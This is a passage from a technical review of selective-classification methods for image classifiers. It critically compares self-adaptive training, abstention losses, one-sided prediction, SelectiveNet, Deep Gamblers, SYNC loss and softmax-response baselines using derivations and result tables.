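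The targets move slowly. If the network gives a label a probability of 0.5 in every epoch, its target is still 0.68 after 100 epochs and 0.52 after a full training run of 300. Huang and colleagues estimate that storing complete targets for ImageNet takes about 4.5 gigabytes. But the abstention loss uses only the entry for the given label, so it is enough to store one number per image, which takes about 5 megabytes.

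Its ideal reject output is easy to calculate if one holds the targets at the true class probabilities ηₖ. An input like x has label k with probability ηₖ, and the loss then gives output k the weight ηₖ. The average weight on output k is therefore ηₖ², which leaves 1 − Σ ηₖ² for the reject output. As with the K + 1 loss, the best outputs are proportional to the weights, which here already sum to 1. So

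p_reject = 1 − Σ ηₖ².

This is the probability that two labels drawn independently for the same input would disagree. With two classes it equals 2p(1 − p), which ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule. With more classes the rankings differ slightly. Chow's rule ranks the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) equally, but here they give 0.48 and 0.56, compared with 0 and 0.73 for the gambler's loss at o = 2.2. The difference nearly disappears when the chance of error is small. At 5%, the ideal output is always between 0.095 and 0.0975.

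Real targets don't stay at ηₖ, because they follow the network's outputs. The ideal class outputs, ηₖ², are lower than ηₖ, so the update as written would keep pulling the targets down. If this continued indefinitely, the ideal network would reject every input whose class was at all uncertain. Rescaling the class outputs to sum to 1 before each update would instead concentrate the targets on the most likely class, and the ideal reject output would approach 1 − p, which gives Chow's ranking. In both cases, the updates are so slow that 300 epochs move the targets only part of the way toward these limits.

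### Results of self-adaptive training

The experiments used the published Deep Gamblers code and the same VGG-16 network, with three runs per dataset. The SVHN results come from the paper's extended version (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), also called *Self-Adaptive Training*. The table gives the selective risk in per cent.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Cats vs. Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 2.75 | 3.01 |
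| 95% | 3.37 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 85% | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.44 | – | – |
| 70% | 0.34 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, self-adaptive training is clearly better than the threshold at every coverage, but only slightly better than Deep Gamblers, which had marginally lower risks at 85% and 80% coverage. Huang and colleagues claim relative improvements of up to 50%, but gains that large appear only on Cats vs. Dogs at the lower coverages. At 80% coverage on that dataset, self-adaptive training makes about 6 errors in 4,000 answers, compared with 14 for SelectiveNet and 18 for Deep Gamblers.

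Better classification is again a competing explanation. At full coverage, self-adaptive training made 11% fewer errors than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 15% fewer than Deep Gamblers on SVHN. Moving targets can produce gains of this size without any reject output. In a separate experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10 classification, they raised a ResNet-34's accuracy from 95.32% to 95.80%, a 10% reduction in errors.

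Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement over Deep Gamblers to using the network's predictions in training. That may well be true, but the predictions could have produced a better classifier or a better reject output. Testing a softmax-response threshold on the same trained network would have separated the two effects.

### An abstention loss for noisy labels

Huang and colleagues named Deep Gamblers and another 2019 method as their inspirations. The other method, from Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, also adds a reject output, but its main purpose is to let the network abstain on training examples with unreliable labels. Let q_y = p_y/(1 − p_reject) be the true class's share of the class outputs. The loss is

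(1 − p_reject)·(−log q_y) − α·log(1 − p_reject).

Raising the reject output shrinks the cross-entropy on an example but adds a penalty that depends on α. If L is the average cross-entropy on inputs like x, the loss is smallest at p_reject = 1 − α/L when L is above α, and at p_reject = 0 otherwise. With ideal class outputs, L is the entropy of the class probabilities. At α = 0.4, the two inputs with a 40% error chance, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), get reject outputs of 0.41 and 0.58. The reject output therefore ranks inputs by entropy, as SelectiveNet's gate does.

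A trained network doesn't settle at these values if α is constant. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that, over long training, it ends up abstaining on everything or nothing. If α is very small, the reject output quickly approaches 1 and the network stops learning, much as in the Deep Gamblers collapse. Otherwise, the network keeps learning the training labels until L falls below α even on the mislabelled examples, and abstaining no longer lowers the loss.

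They therefore train without abstention for the first 20 epochs, then start α low and raise it steadily. At first the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, then on fewer and fewer. Very long training still leads to memorisation, so they use a validation set to decide when to stop.

They tested the method on STL-10, a set of 5,000 training and 8,000 test photographs. They put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged test images and hardly any others. This is useful in itself because it identifies a visible feature that goes with unreliable labels. But when they thresholded this network's softmax response, its risk–coverage curve was almost the same as an ordinary network's. The clear improvement came from removing the training images on which the network had abstained and training an ordinary network on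 the rest.

In a harder version, they randomised the labels of all the monkey images. The network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set, while an ordinary network gave many of them confident wrong labels. Here the abstaining network did perform slightly but consistently better than a threshold.

When the label noise wasn't tied to a particular kind of image, Thulasidasan and colleagues used the method only to clean the data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, it removed 41% of the training set and left about 3% noise in the rest. An ordinary ResNet-34 reached 90.7% accuracy when trained on the cleaned data, compared with 85.4% on the full noisy set and 91.0% on the set with exactly the randomly labelled images removed. They removed the images whose labels still disagreed with the network's class outputs, so even the cleaning didn't rely directly on the reject output.

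## One-sided prediction and its 2021 test of both approaches

Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training use an extra output for rejection. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, published in its final form in 2021, Gangrade and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither that output nor a gate. For each class, the method looks for the largest region of inputs it can assign to that class with few mistakes, and it rejects any input that lies in none of the regions. They also compared SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers with a plain threshold, using the same type of network for all three, and found that neither consistently beat the threshold.

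### One region for each class

Let e be the limit on raw error, and let Tₖ be the region for class k. A false positive of Tₖ is an input inside it whose true class is not k. The full problem is to choose regions with the largest total probability such that the false positives have a total probability of at most e and no two regions overlap. The no-overlap condition is the hard one because it makes each region's shape depend on all the others.

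Gangrade and colleagues drop it. They give each class a share eₖ of the error limit, which leaves K separate problems:

maximise P(X in Tₖ) subject to P(X in Tₖ and Y ≠ k) ≤ eₖ.

One-sided prediction extends the pair of one-sided classifiers that two of its authors had used for budget learning. If some regions do overlap, any tie-breaking rule works. In the theory, the input goes to the lowest-numbered class.

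In the earlier example with x uniform on [0, 1] and class 1 having probability x, a raw-error limit of 1% gives each class 0.5%. The largest regions are then x > 0.9 for class 1 and x ≤ 0.1 for class 2. These regions don't overlap, and together they reach the best possible coverage of 20%.

This happens more generally if the regions can have any shape. The split of the error limit that gives the largest total then uses the same cut-off for every class, and Tₖ contains the inputs where class k's true probability exceeds that cut-off. The regions can overlap only if the cut-off is below one half. Otherwise they make the same decisions as Chow's rule.

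### Why overlaps cost little coverage

For restricted families of regions, the paper proves that the final coverage is at most 2e below the best possible. Dropping a condition can't make the best total smaller, so the probabilities of the regions add up to at least the best coverage. The final coverage can be lower than this sum because an input that lies in two regions is counted twice in the sum but covered only once by the classifier.

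An input that lies in N regions has only one true class, so it is a false positive for at least N − 1 of them. The false positives of all the regions have a total probability of at most e, so the average number of surplus regions per input is also at most e. This average equals the amount of double counting, so the loss of coverage is at most e, half the bound in the proposition. The paper's proof gets 2e because it counts an overlapping input N times, where N − 1 would be enough.

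Even the looser bound allows a loss of only one percentage point when the limit is 0.5%, but it allows 20 points when the limit is 10%, so the guarantee is mainly useful when errors must be rare. The guarantee applies to the best regions in the family, and choosing regions by counting errors on n training examples adds a further shortfall that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. A network trained on a smooth loss has no such guarantee.

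### The training objective

The method uses an ordinary network with K softmax outputs pₖ(x), and region k is where pₖ(x) is above a threshold. Two averages replace the counts:

- Aₖ is the average of −log pₖ(x) over training examples of class k. It is small when the region covers its own class.
- Bₖ is the average of −log(1 − pₖ(x)) over training examples of all other classes. It is small when the region has few false positives.

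(The first version of Aₖ averaged over all examples, but training was unstable because pₖ is close to zero on most examples of other classes. The change raises the paper's bound from 2e to 3e.)

Setting a limit bₖ on each Bₖ by hand would require a search that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Gangrade and colleagues instead let training set the limits, through

Σₖ [Aₖ + λₖ(Bₖ − bₖ) + μbₖ].

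Gradient descent lowers this objective over the network's weights and the limits bₖ, while gradient ascent raises it over the multipliers λₖ ≥ 0. A multiplier grows while its class is over the limit, which puts more weight on that class's false positives. The user tunes the constant μ, which sets the penalty for loosening a limit.

This looks quite different from ordinary training, but much of the difference disappears at the balance point. The derivative with respect to bₖ is μ − λₖ, so the limits stop moving only when every multiplier equals μ. The loss is then Σₖ (Aₖ + μBₖ). On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, this amounts to a loss per image of

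−log p_y − (μ/9) Σⱼ≠ᵧ log(1 − pⱼ),

where y is the true class. The first term is cross-entropy. At the selected μ of 0.49, the weight on each wrong class is 0.054, so the second term adds about 5% to the loss on a confidently misclassified image. The exact minimiser still outputs the true class probabilities, as it does for cross-entropy.

The multipliers may not have reached the balance point. At the paper's learning rates, each could move by only about 0.2 over the whole CIFAR-10 run, so their starting values probably mattered. But even a multiplier of 1 would give each wrong class a weight of only 0.11.

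With two classes, the new term adds nothing, because p₁ + p₂ = 1 and so −log(1 − pⱼ) for the wrong class equals −log p_y. On Cats vs. Dogs the objective is therefore cross-entropy, scaled by a constant if the multipliers are equal and weighted differently for cats and dogs if they aren't.

Training started from a network already trained with cross-entropy and continued for 200 epochs, updating the last layer in every epoch and the earlier layers only in every twentieth. Gangrade and colleagues repeated this for 30 values of μ, tried 100 thresholds on each network, and kept the combination of network and threshold that had the highest coverage on validation images while staying within the error limit.

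### The comparison

All four methods used a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs. SelectiveNet was tested with 40 target coverages and Deep Gamblers with 40 payoffs, with 100 thresholds for each. The table gives the percentage coverage on test images for three limits on raw error.

| Data and error limit | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
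| CIFAR-10, 2% | 80.6 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 74.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 64.1 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| SVHN, 2% | 95.8 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| SVHN, 1% | 90.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 82.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 2% | 90.5 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 1% | 85.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 0.5% | 78.7 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 70.5 |

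One-sided prediction had the highest coverage in every row. The plain threshold beat SelectiveNet in eight of the nine rows and Deep Gamblers in five. On SVHN at 0.5%, its coverage was 4.3 points lower than Deep Gamblers' and 1.9 points lower than SelectiveNet's.

A second set of results fixed the coverage and compared raw errors, again in per cent.

| Data and coverage | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet |
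|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 9.74 | 9.58 | 10.81 | 11.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 95% | 6.98 | 8.74 | 8.21 | 8.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 4.67 | 6.52 | 6.14 | 6.45 |
| SVHN, 100% | 4.27 | 3.86 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| SVHN, 95% | 1.83 | 1.86 | 2.05 | 2.53 |
| SVHN, 90% | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 100% | 5.93 | 5.72 | 6.16 | 7.36 |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 95% | 2.97 | 3.46 | 4.28 | 5.10 |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 90% | 1.74 | 2.28 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

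In this test, the threshold did worse than both trained methods on CIFAR-10 at 95% and 90% coverage, although its network was the most accurate of the four at full coverage. On the other two datasets, the threshold did better than both at every coverage level.

Gangrade and colleagues meant to search Deep Gamblers payoffs from 1 to 10 but mistakenly searched only from 1 to 2. When they repeated the search over the full range, again with 40 values, coverage on CIFAR-10 at the 0.5% limit fell from 57.8% to 56.1%, so the mistake hadn't put Deep Gamblers at a disadvantage. They attribute the drop to the coarser spacing, since the best payoffs lay below 2, and they kept the original figures. The payoff they selected for CIFAR-10 was 1.18, far from the 2.2 in the original Deep Gamblers experiments, which suggests that the best payoff depends heavily on the network and its training.

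### The winner is also a softmax threshold

After training, one-sided prediction picks the class with the largest softmax output and accepts the input if that output is at least a threshold t, a rule known as softmax response. On CIFAR-10, t was 0.8884 at the 0.5% error limit. Gangrade and colleagues trained for 20 error limits on this dataset, from 0.5% to 10%, and the same μ was best at every limit, so one network with an adjustable threshold could be used for the whole range. They found this unexpected and took it as a sign that their training method could be improved.

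The test compares two ways of training a classifier for use with the same score. The one-sided network's gain comes from better ranking of inputs, since it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at full coverage on all three datasets. This avoids the confound in the original Deep Gamblers results on CIFAR-10.

It is less clear that the one-sided objective produced the better ranking. On Cats vs. Dogs the objective reduces to cross-entropy, yet coverage at the 0.5% limit rose from 73.2% to 78.7%. That gain would have to come from the 200 extra epochs, the slow updates to the earlier layers, or the choice among 30 networks on validation images. The baseline seems to have been a single network with no extra training. A fair control would continue training the baseline in the same way with plain cross-entropy and choose among as many runs.

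The reported results suggest that the code may not match the published description. The paper reports that, at the 2% limit, the regions overlapped on 0.07% of Cats vs. Dogs images before tie-breaking. Two softmax outputs that sum to 1 can both exceed a common threshold only if it is below one half, and then the classifier answers every image. But the reported coverage was 90.5%. If the outputs were not normalised by a softmax, the objective would differ from cross-entropy, and the final rule would threshold some other kind of score.

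### A weak baseline at high coverage

Rejecting about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images lowered the ordinary network's error only from 9.58% to 8.74%. In the SelectiveNet paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a drop from 6.79% to 4.55% at the same rejection rate.

The two papers measure error differently, and converting both figures to selective risk widens the gap between them. The 8.74% is raw error at 95.2% coverage, which corresponds to a selective risk of about 9.2%. The 4.55% is already a selective risk.

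Converting the results to raw error shows how often the ordinary network was wrong on the images it rejected. If the ranking works, the network should be wrong most often on the images it rejects first.

| Network | Wrong among the first 5% rejected | Wrong among the next 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-32, 2021 | 18% | 47% |
| One-sided ResNet-32, 2021 | 57% | 45% |
| Ordinary VGG-16, SelectiveNet paper | 49% | 34% |

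The 2021 baseline misclassified about 84 of its roughly 475 least confident images, but more than twice as many of the next 473. This is the reverse of what a confidence ranking should produce, since the least confident images should contain the most errors. Gangrade and colleagues noticed that the slope of the curve changed sharply near full coverage and called it curious, but didn't explain it.

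The architecture is one possible cause. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a VGG-16 with dropout, trained it for 300 epochs, and got a more accurate network. But residual networks don't generally gain so little from rejection. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an error of 7.1%, and rejecting the least confident 10% by softmax response cut this to 3.6%. In the 2021 test, rejecting 9.5% lowered the selective risk only from 9.6% to 7.2%.

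The scoring code may be wrong. According to the paper, the baseline rejects an image when its softmax output is below t, with t = 0.0445 for CIFAR-10 at the 0.5% limit. The largest of ten outputs that sum to 1 is at least 0.1, so this rule would reject nothing. The code may have used 1 minus the largest output, which gives the same ranking, or some other score. A different score could explain the reversed order in the table, but it would also mean that the baseline wasn't softmax response.

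Whatever the cause, the CIFAR-10 results at 95% and 90% coverage are poor evidence for any of the trained methods. This fault affects the low-error results less, because at 60% coverage the methods reject both groups of badly ordered images anyway. But a network or score that fails at one end of the ranking could easily be weaker than usual at the other.

### Later comparisons

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) compared one-sided prediction with their own new score in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper. They save copies of an ordinary network throughout training and check how often each copy's label for an image differs from the final one. Disagreements late in training count most, and the classifier rejects images with too many of them. The score needs no change to the loss or the architecture.

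On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, this method covered 74.2% of images at 0.5% error, compared with 64.1% for one-sided prediction. On SVHN it covered 83.9% against 82.4%, and on Cats vs. Dogs 77.5% against 78.7%. This method met a stricter error limit, because Rabanser and colleagues define error as selective risk, the error rate among accepted images. At 77.5% coverage, a selective risk of 0.5% means errors on 0.39% of all images, so the small loss on Cats vs. Dogs might become a win if both methods used the same measure.

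The figures for one-sided prediction, softmax response, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers match the 2021 tables digit for digit, as do the selected settings, so this was not an independent rerun of the 2021 test. Any fault in the 2021 baseline carried over. The new score still shows that a ResNet-32 trained only to classify, with an error of 9.57% at full coverage, can support a much better ranking than the 2021 threshold achieved.

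The 2022 paper's main experiments used VGG-16, where the older methods ranked in the reverse order. At a selective risk of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers covered 75.2%, SelectiveNet 74.7% and the softmax threshold 71.2%. The threshold's error also fell as expected, from 6.07% to 4.48% at 95% coverage. Although it ranked last, the threshold had higher coverage and a lower raw error (0.36% against 0.51%) than one-sided prediction had on the ResNet-32. Differences between networks and training recipes were thus larger than the gain the 2021 paper attributed to its method.

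Nobody appears to have published an independent test of one-sided prediction since 2021. The 2025 version of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues cites the method but leaves it out of the experiments, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* doesn't include it among its 18 methods.

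## Replacing the learned reject score with the classifier's own confidence

One-sided prediction changes how a network trains, then thresholds its softmax response as usual. Feng and colleagues (ICLR 2023) applied the same last step to three older methods. They trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training as published, discarded the gate or reject output, and ranked the test images by the largest of the K class outputs. The network and the labels it assigns stay the same, and only the order in which the system rejects images changes, so any difference in selective risk must come from the score.

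The table gives the selective risk on ImageNet-100 at 80% coverage, along with that of an ordinary network.

| Network | Ranked by its learned score | Ranked by softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 6.00% | 4.47% |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.21% | 4.52% |
| Self-adaptive training | 5.20% | 4.46% |
| Ordinary network | – | 4.99% |

Replacing the learned score with softmax response removed a quarter of SelectiveNet's errors and about 13% to 14% of the errors of the other two methods. The change needs no extra computation, since the network already computes the class outputs. All three methods did worse than an ordinary network with a threshold when they used their own scores, but about half a percentage point better than it when they used softmax response.

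For the two methods with a reject output, the swap may not completely remove the learned score's influence. The K + 1 outputs sum to 1, so a high reject output lowers the class outputs unless they are rescaled. In an ideal Deep Gamblers network that bets only on the most likely class, the largest class output is 1 minus the reject output, so the two scores rank inputs in the same order. The swap did change the results, so real networks are evidently some way from that ideal.

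### Fewer mistakes or a better order?

Feng and colleagues conclude that the trained methods perform well because their classifiers generalise better, not because of their selection mechanisms. At full coverage, the ordinary network's accuracy was 85.7%, and the other three networks' accuracies were between 86.2% and 86.5%.

Counting the mistakes that rejection removes is one way to check this. Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that rejects all its wrong answers first. If the ideal classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, it makes no errors at any coverage up to a, and its accuracy at a higher coverage c is a/c. All four networks here are more than 80% accurate, so if they rejected their wrong answers first, they would make no errors at 80% coverage.

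Per 1,000 images, the ordinary network makes about 143 mistakes. Rejecting 200 images removes about 103 of these mistakes and leaves 40. The networks trained to abstain start with 135 to 138 mistakes, and 36 remain after rejection when the images are ranked by softmax response. Rejection therefore removes 99 to 102 of their mistakes, no more than for the ordinary network, and they end up with fewer because they started with fewer.

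This supports the explanation that the classifier itself is better, but doesn't fully settle it. Rejecting inputs by confidence removed 72% of the ordinary network's mistakes and 73% to 74% of the other networks' mistakes, so the others may also rank inputs very slightly better. SelectiveNet's own gate removed only about 65%.

### Repeats on other data

Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) repeated the swap for Deep Gamblers (DG) and self-adaptive training (SAT) in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, and included an ordinary network for comparison. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether an annotator had labelled the face "attractive". The table gives the selective risk in per cent, averaged over five runs.

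| Data and coverage | Ordinary, softmax response | DG, reject output | DG, softmax response | SAT, reject output | SAT, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100% | 27.19 | 27.12 | 27.12 | 26.98 | 26.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 17.09 | 17.20 | 16.89 | 16.84 | 16.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 4.36 | 5.48 | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 0.78 | 1.65 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| CelebA, 100% | 19.30 | 19.26 | 19.26 | 19.20 | 19.20 |
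| CelebA, 80% | 13.37 | 14.36 | 13.43 | 13.38 | 13.17 |
| CelebA, 50% | 5.92 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 5.68 | 5.71 |
| CelebA, 20% | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 1.21 |

On CIFAR-100, softmax response beats the reject output in every comparison. Special training adds little beyond that. At 80% coverage, self-adaptive training with softmax response is 0.45 points better than the ordinary network, but the ordinary network's results varied by about that much between runs. Deep Gamblers with softmax response performs almost the same as the ordinary network at 50% coverage and worse at 20%.

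CelebA is an exception to the claim in Feng and colleagues' abstract that softmax response does better "consistently, across all coverages and all datasets". For Deep Gamblers, the reject output was clearly better than softmax response on the same network at 40% coverage and below, and selecting by it gave a third fewer errors at 20%. For self-adaptive training, the two scores were close, with the reject output marginally ahead at 60% and below.

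The number of classes may explain this. Wu and colleagues suggest that an extra output is harder to learn when there are more classes. The losses also play a part. With two classes, the ideal reject outputs of both methods rank inputs by their probability of error (for Deep Gamblers, at payoffs below 2), but with more classes they don't always do so. The learned score therefore has a disadvantage on CIFAR-100 that it doesn't have on CelebA. This explains why the reject output catches up with softmax response, but not why it overtakes it.

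Results on CIFAR-10, the data set for which most of these methods became known, were too close to tell the methods apart. At 80% coverage, the ordinary network in the same experiments had a risk of 0.68%. Self-adaptive training had a risk of 0.74% with its reject output and 0.71% with softmax response, and Deep Gamblers had 0.72% and 0.86%, respectively. These risks correspond to between 54 and 69 errors in 8,000 answers, and a single method's count typically varied by six to eight errors from run to run. At 95% and 90% coverage, the ordinary network did at least as well as either method with its published reject score.

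Rabanser and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-10. They matched the accuracy of their networks to earlier work, so at full coverage self-adaptive training had an error of 6.06% and the ordinary network 6.07%. At 90% coverage, the errors were 1.90% and 2.78%, respectively. Higher accuracy at full coverage can't explain that gap, which at face value counts against Feng's account.

But the ordinary network may have been a weak one. Wu's group also trained an ordinary VGG-16, which was slightly less accurate at full coverage (6.25% error) but had an error of only 2.19% at 90% coverage. The two ordinary networks differ by 0.59 points at that coverage, which is two-thirds of the gap attributed to the special training. Rabanser's group also did not rank the self-adaptive network's predictions by softmax response, so the class outputs could have contained the better order too.

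### SelectiveNet at low coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv trained and tested SelectiveNet at coverages from 70% to 95%. Feng and colleagues tried lower coverages, and the method failed on ImageNet-100. It got about 49% of its answers wrong when trained for 20% coverage, and about 99% wrong when trained for 10%, which is the error rate of random guessing among 100 classes. No confidence score could fix this, because the prediction head's labels were no better than guesses.

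The weak coverage penalty is a plausible cause. Suppose the code leaves out the division by coverage in the selective risk, as the GitHub reimplementation does. An untrained network with 100 classes has an average loss of log 100, or about 4.6, so at a soft coverage φ the loss is

4.6φ + 32(c − φ)²,

which is lowest at φ = c − 0.072. With a target of 80%, the gate at first heads for about 73%, which does little harm. With a target of 10%, it heads for less than 3%, and the prediction head gets little more than a quarter of the training signal it was supposed to get. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at such low outputs, so the gate reopens slowly. The auxiliary head learns from every image regardless, so the failed network may well contain a working classifier, in the head that SelectiveNet discards.

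A later experiment suggests that the coverage target used in training causes the damage. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* also ran SelectiveNet on ImageNet-100 and reported an error of 4.00% at 10% coverage. It lists only one full-coverage error with these results, so they probably came from a single network that was trained for a higher coverage and then evaluated at different thresholds.

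Even when the gate did not collapse, it was poor at ranking the images it was most confident about. On CIFAR-100, its selective risk was 10.4% at 50% coverage and 9.0% at 10% coverage, so tightening the threshold hardly helped. Ranking the images by the same network's softmax response instead reduced the risk from 4.2% to 1.1% over the same range. The gate is trained to separate images above a loss cut-off from those below it, which does little to order the accepted ones.

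### Rewarding confident outputs

Feng and colleagues also added a term to the training loss, an idea they took from semi-supervised learning. The new loss is

self-adaptive loss + β·H,

where H is the average entropy of the class outputs. Minimising it makes the network commit itself to one class. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* gives their reason: with an extra class in the loss, the network may overfit to the examples that are easier to classify.

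With two classes, the term pushes up the logit of the class in the lead by

β·p(1 − p)·log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is that class's output. This is zero at p = 0.5, about 0.22β at 0.8 and 0.05β at 0.99. An input on which the network is undecided gets no push, one with a moderate lead gets the largest, and one that is nearly certain gets little.

The entropy term doesn't depend on the label, so two inputs with the same outputs get the same push from it, even if one answer is much more likely to be wrong. The term therefore can't directly correct an uneven ranking, although it resembles the reverse of label smoothing, which Xia and colleagues showed holds the top logit down most when the answer is probably right.

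The term also barely changes the ideal outputs. Added to ordinary cross-entropy with two classes and β = 0.1, it turns a true probability of 0.88 into an output of 0.90. For any β below 1, it doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence. If the term helps, it must be by changing how real networks fit limited data.

The published gains are on ImageNet and two fine-grained datasets, Stanford Cars and Food101. On ImageNet, self-adaptive training with its reject output had a selective risk of 18.14% at 80% coverage and 6.82% at 50%. With the entropy term and softmax response, the risks were 16.83% and 5.57%. The full-coverage error barely changed, from 27.41% to 27.27%, so the improvement here is almost all in the ranking. But this comparison changes both the loss and the score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

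Wu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-100, where the entropy term made almost no difference. With softmax response as the score, the risk at 80% coverage was 16.64% without the term and 16.71% with it.

The benchmark paper's results on Stanford Cars are mixed. At 90% coverage, the term lowered the error of self-adaptive training with softmax response from 13.1% to 11.5%, just below the 11.6% error of an ordinary network with a threshold. Adding the term to SelectiveNet, again with softmax response, raised the error from 24.5% to 41.1%.

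The result was similar on pol, a tabular data set. At a target coverage of 80%, SelectiveNet with the entropy term had an error of 0.3% when the gate's score ranked the inputs and 4.7% when softmax response ranked them. This is the clearest evidence against always replacing the gate's score with softmax response. SelectiveNet's prediction head learns little from the inputs that the gate rejects. If the entropy term also applies to those inputs, it trains the head to be confident about them without training it to classify them correctly. The gate's score then contains information that is missing from the head's confidence.

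### Shaping the features instead

Wu's group accepted this replacement and used softmax response as the only score. Their method, CCL-SC, trains the features in the layer below the class outputs. For a training image of class y, it collects other images that the network has labelled y. Those that belong to y are positives, and the rest are negatives. An added loss pulls the image's features towards the positives and away from the negatives, to separate misclassified images from the correctly classified ones they resemble. The method weights this loss for each image by its softmax response, so images that the network is confident about have more influence on training.

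Because mistakes are rare in each batch, the method stores features from earlier batches in two queues, one for correct predictions and one for mistakes. A slowly updated copy of the network computes these features so old and new ones remain comparable. The added loss starts only after a period of ordinary training.

The ImageNet results include a control that most papers in this field lack. With no inputs rejected, the fully trained network was a percentage point more accurate than the networks it was compared with, so the group also tested a copy trained for only 100 epochs, which was about as accurate as those networks. The table gives selective risk in per cent. The figures for self-adaptive training come from Feng's paper.

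| Coverage | SAT, reject output | SAT with entropy term, softmax response | CCL-SC, full training | CCL-SC, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.41 | 27.27 | 26.26 | 27.31 |
| 90% | 22.67 | 21.57 | 20.68 | 21.71 |
| 80% | 18.14 | 16.83 | 15.76 | 16.78 |
| 50% | 6.82 | 5.57 | 4.79 | 5.33 |
| 40% | 4.32 | 3.77 | 2.95 | 3.35 |
| 10% | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

At 80% coverage, the fully trained network is 1.07 points better than self-adaptive training with both of Feng's changes. With accuracy matched, the advantage shrinks to 0.05 points, so nearly all of it came from more accurate labels. At 40% coverage, about half of the advantage remains (0.42 of 0.82 points), so the features seem to improve the ranking among the more confident answers. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so again we can't tell how much of the whole improvement a plain threshold would have achieved.

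### Training the gate to agree with the classifier

SYNC loss, from February 2026, adds the term μ·(g − s^γ)², which ties SelectiveNet's gate g to the softmax response s. It was motivated by the sort of conflict that the swap exposed, where the gate sometimes accepted images for which the classifier gave several classes similar scores and rejected others on which it was confident. Raising s to the power γ changes the spacing of the gate's targets but not their order. At γ = 2.5, softmax responses of 0.9 and 0.5 become targets of 0.77 and 0.18. At γ = 0.5, they become 0.95 and 0.71.

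The term's gradient moves the gate towards the classifier's confidence and the confidence towards the gate. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* treats the second effect as a benefit that calibrates the classifier. But the two scores can also agree because the gate has made the confidence less reliable.

The table gives the selective risk on ImageNet-100 in per cent. "SR" means that softmax response does the ranking.

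| Coverage | SelectiveNet, gate | SelectiveNet, SR | Deep Gamblers, reject output | Deep Gamblers, SR | SYNC, gate | SYNC, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.07 | 21.07 | 20.78 | 20.78 | 20.19 | 20.19 |
| 90% | 16.27 | 15.69 | 19.33 | 15.41 | 14.79 | 15.17 |
| 80% | 11.42 | 11.25 | 19.08 | 11.81 | 10.61 | 11.41 |
| 70% | 8.27 | 8.45 | 18.92 | 9.57 | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| 50% | 5.51 | 4.51 | 18.85 | 6.17 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
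| 20% | 4.37 | 0.93 | 18.73 | 2.67 | 1.27 | 2.33 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 17.53 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The reject output of Deep Gamblers barely helps here. Rejecting images at random would keep the risk at 20.78%, and using the reject output gets it no lower than 17.53%, even when the network answers only one image in ten. The paper attributes this to overfitting. A high payoff would have a similar effect, because it makes the ideal reject output zero for many uncertain inputs.

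The SYNC gate does much better than SelectiveNet's gate at every coverage. It also beats softmax response on its own network at most coverages, by more than two percentage points at 50%, which is the opposite of Feng's finding. The two-way gradient probably contributes to this. At 50% coverage, softmax response has a risk of 5.60% on the SYNC network and 4.51% on the plain SelectiveNet network, although the SYNC network is more accurate at full coverage. Part of the gate's lead over softmax response may therefore come from SYNC training making softmax response worse.

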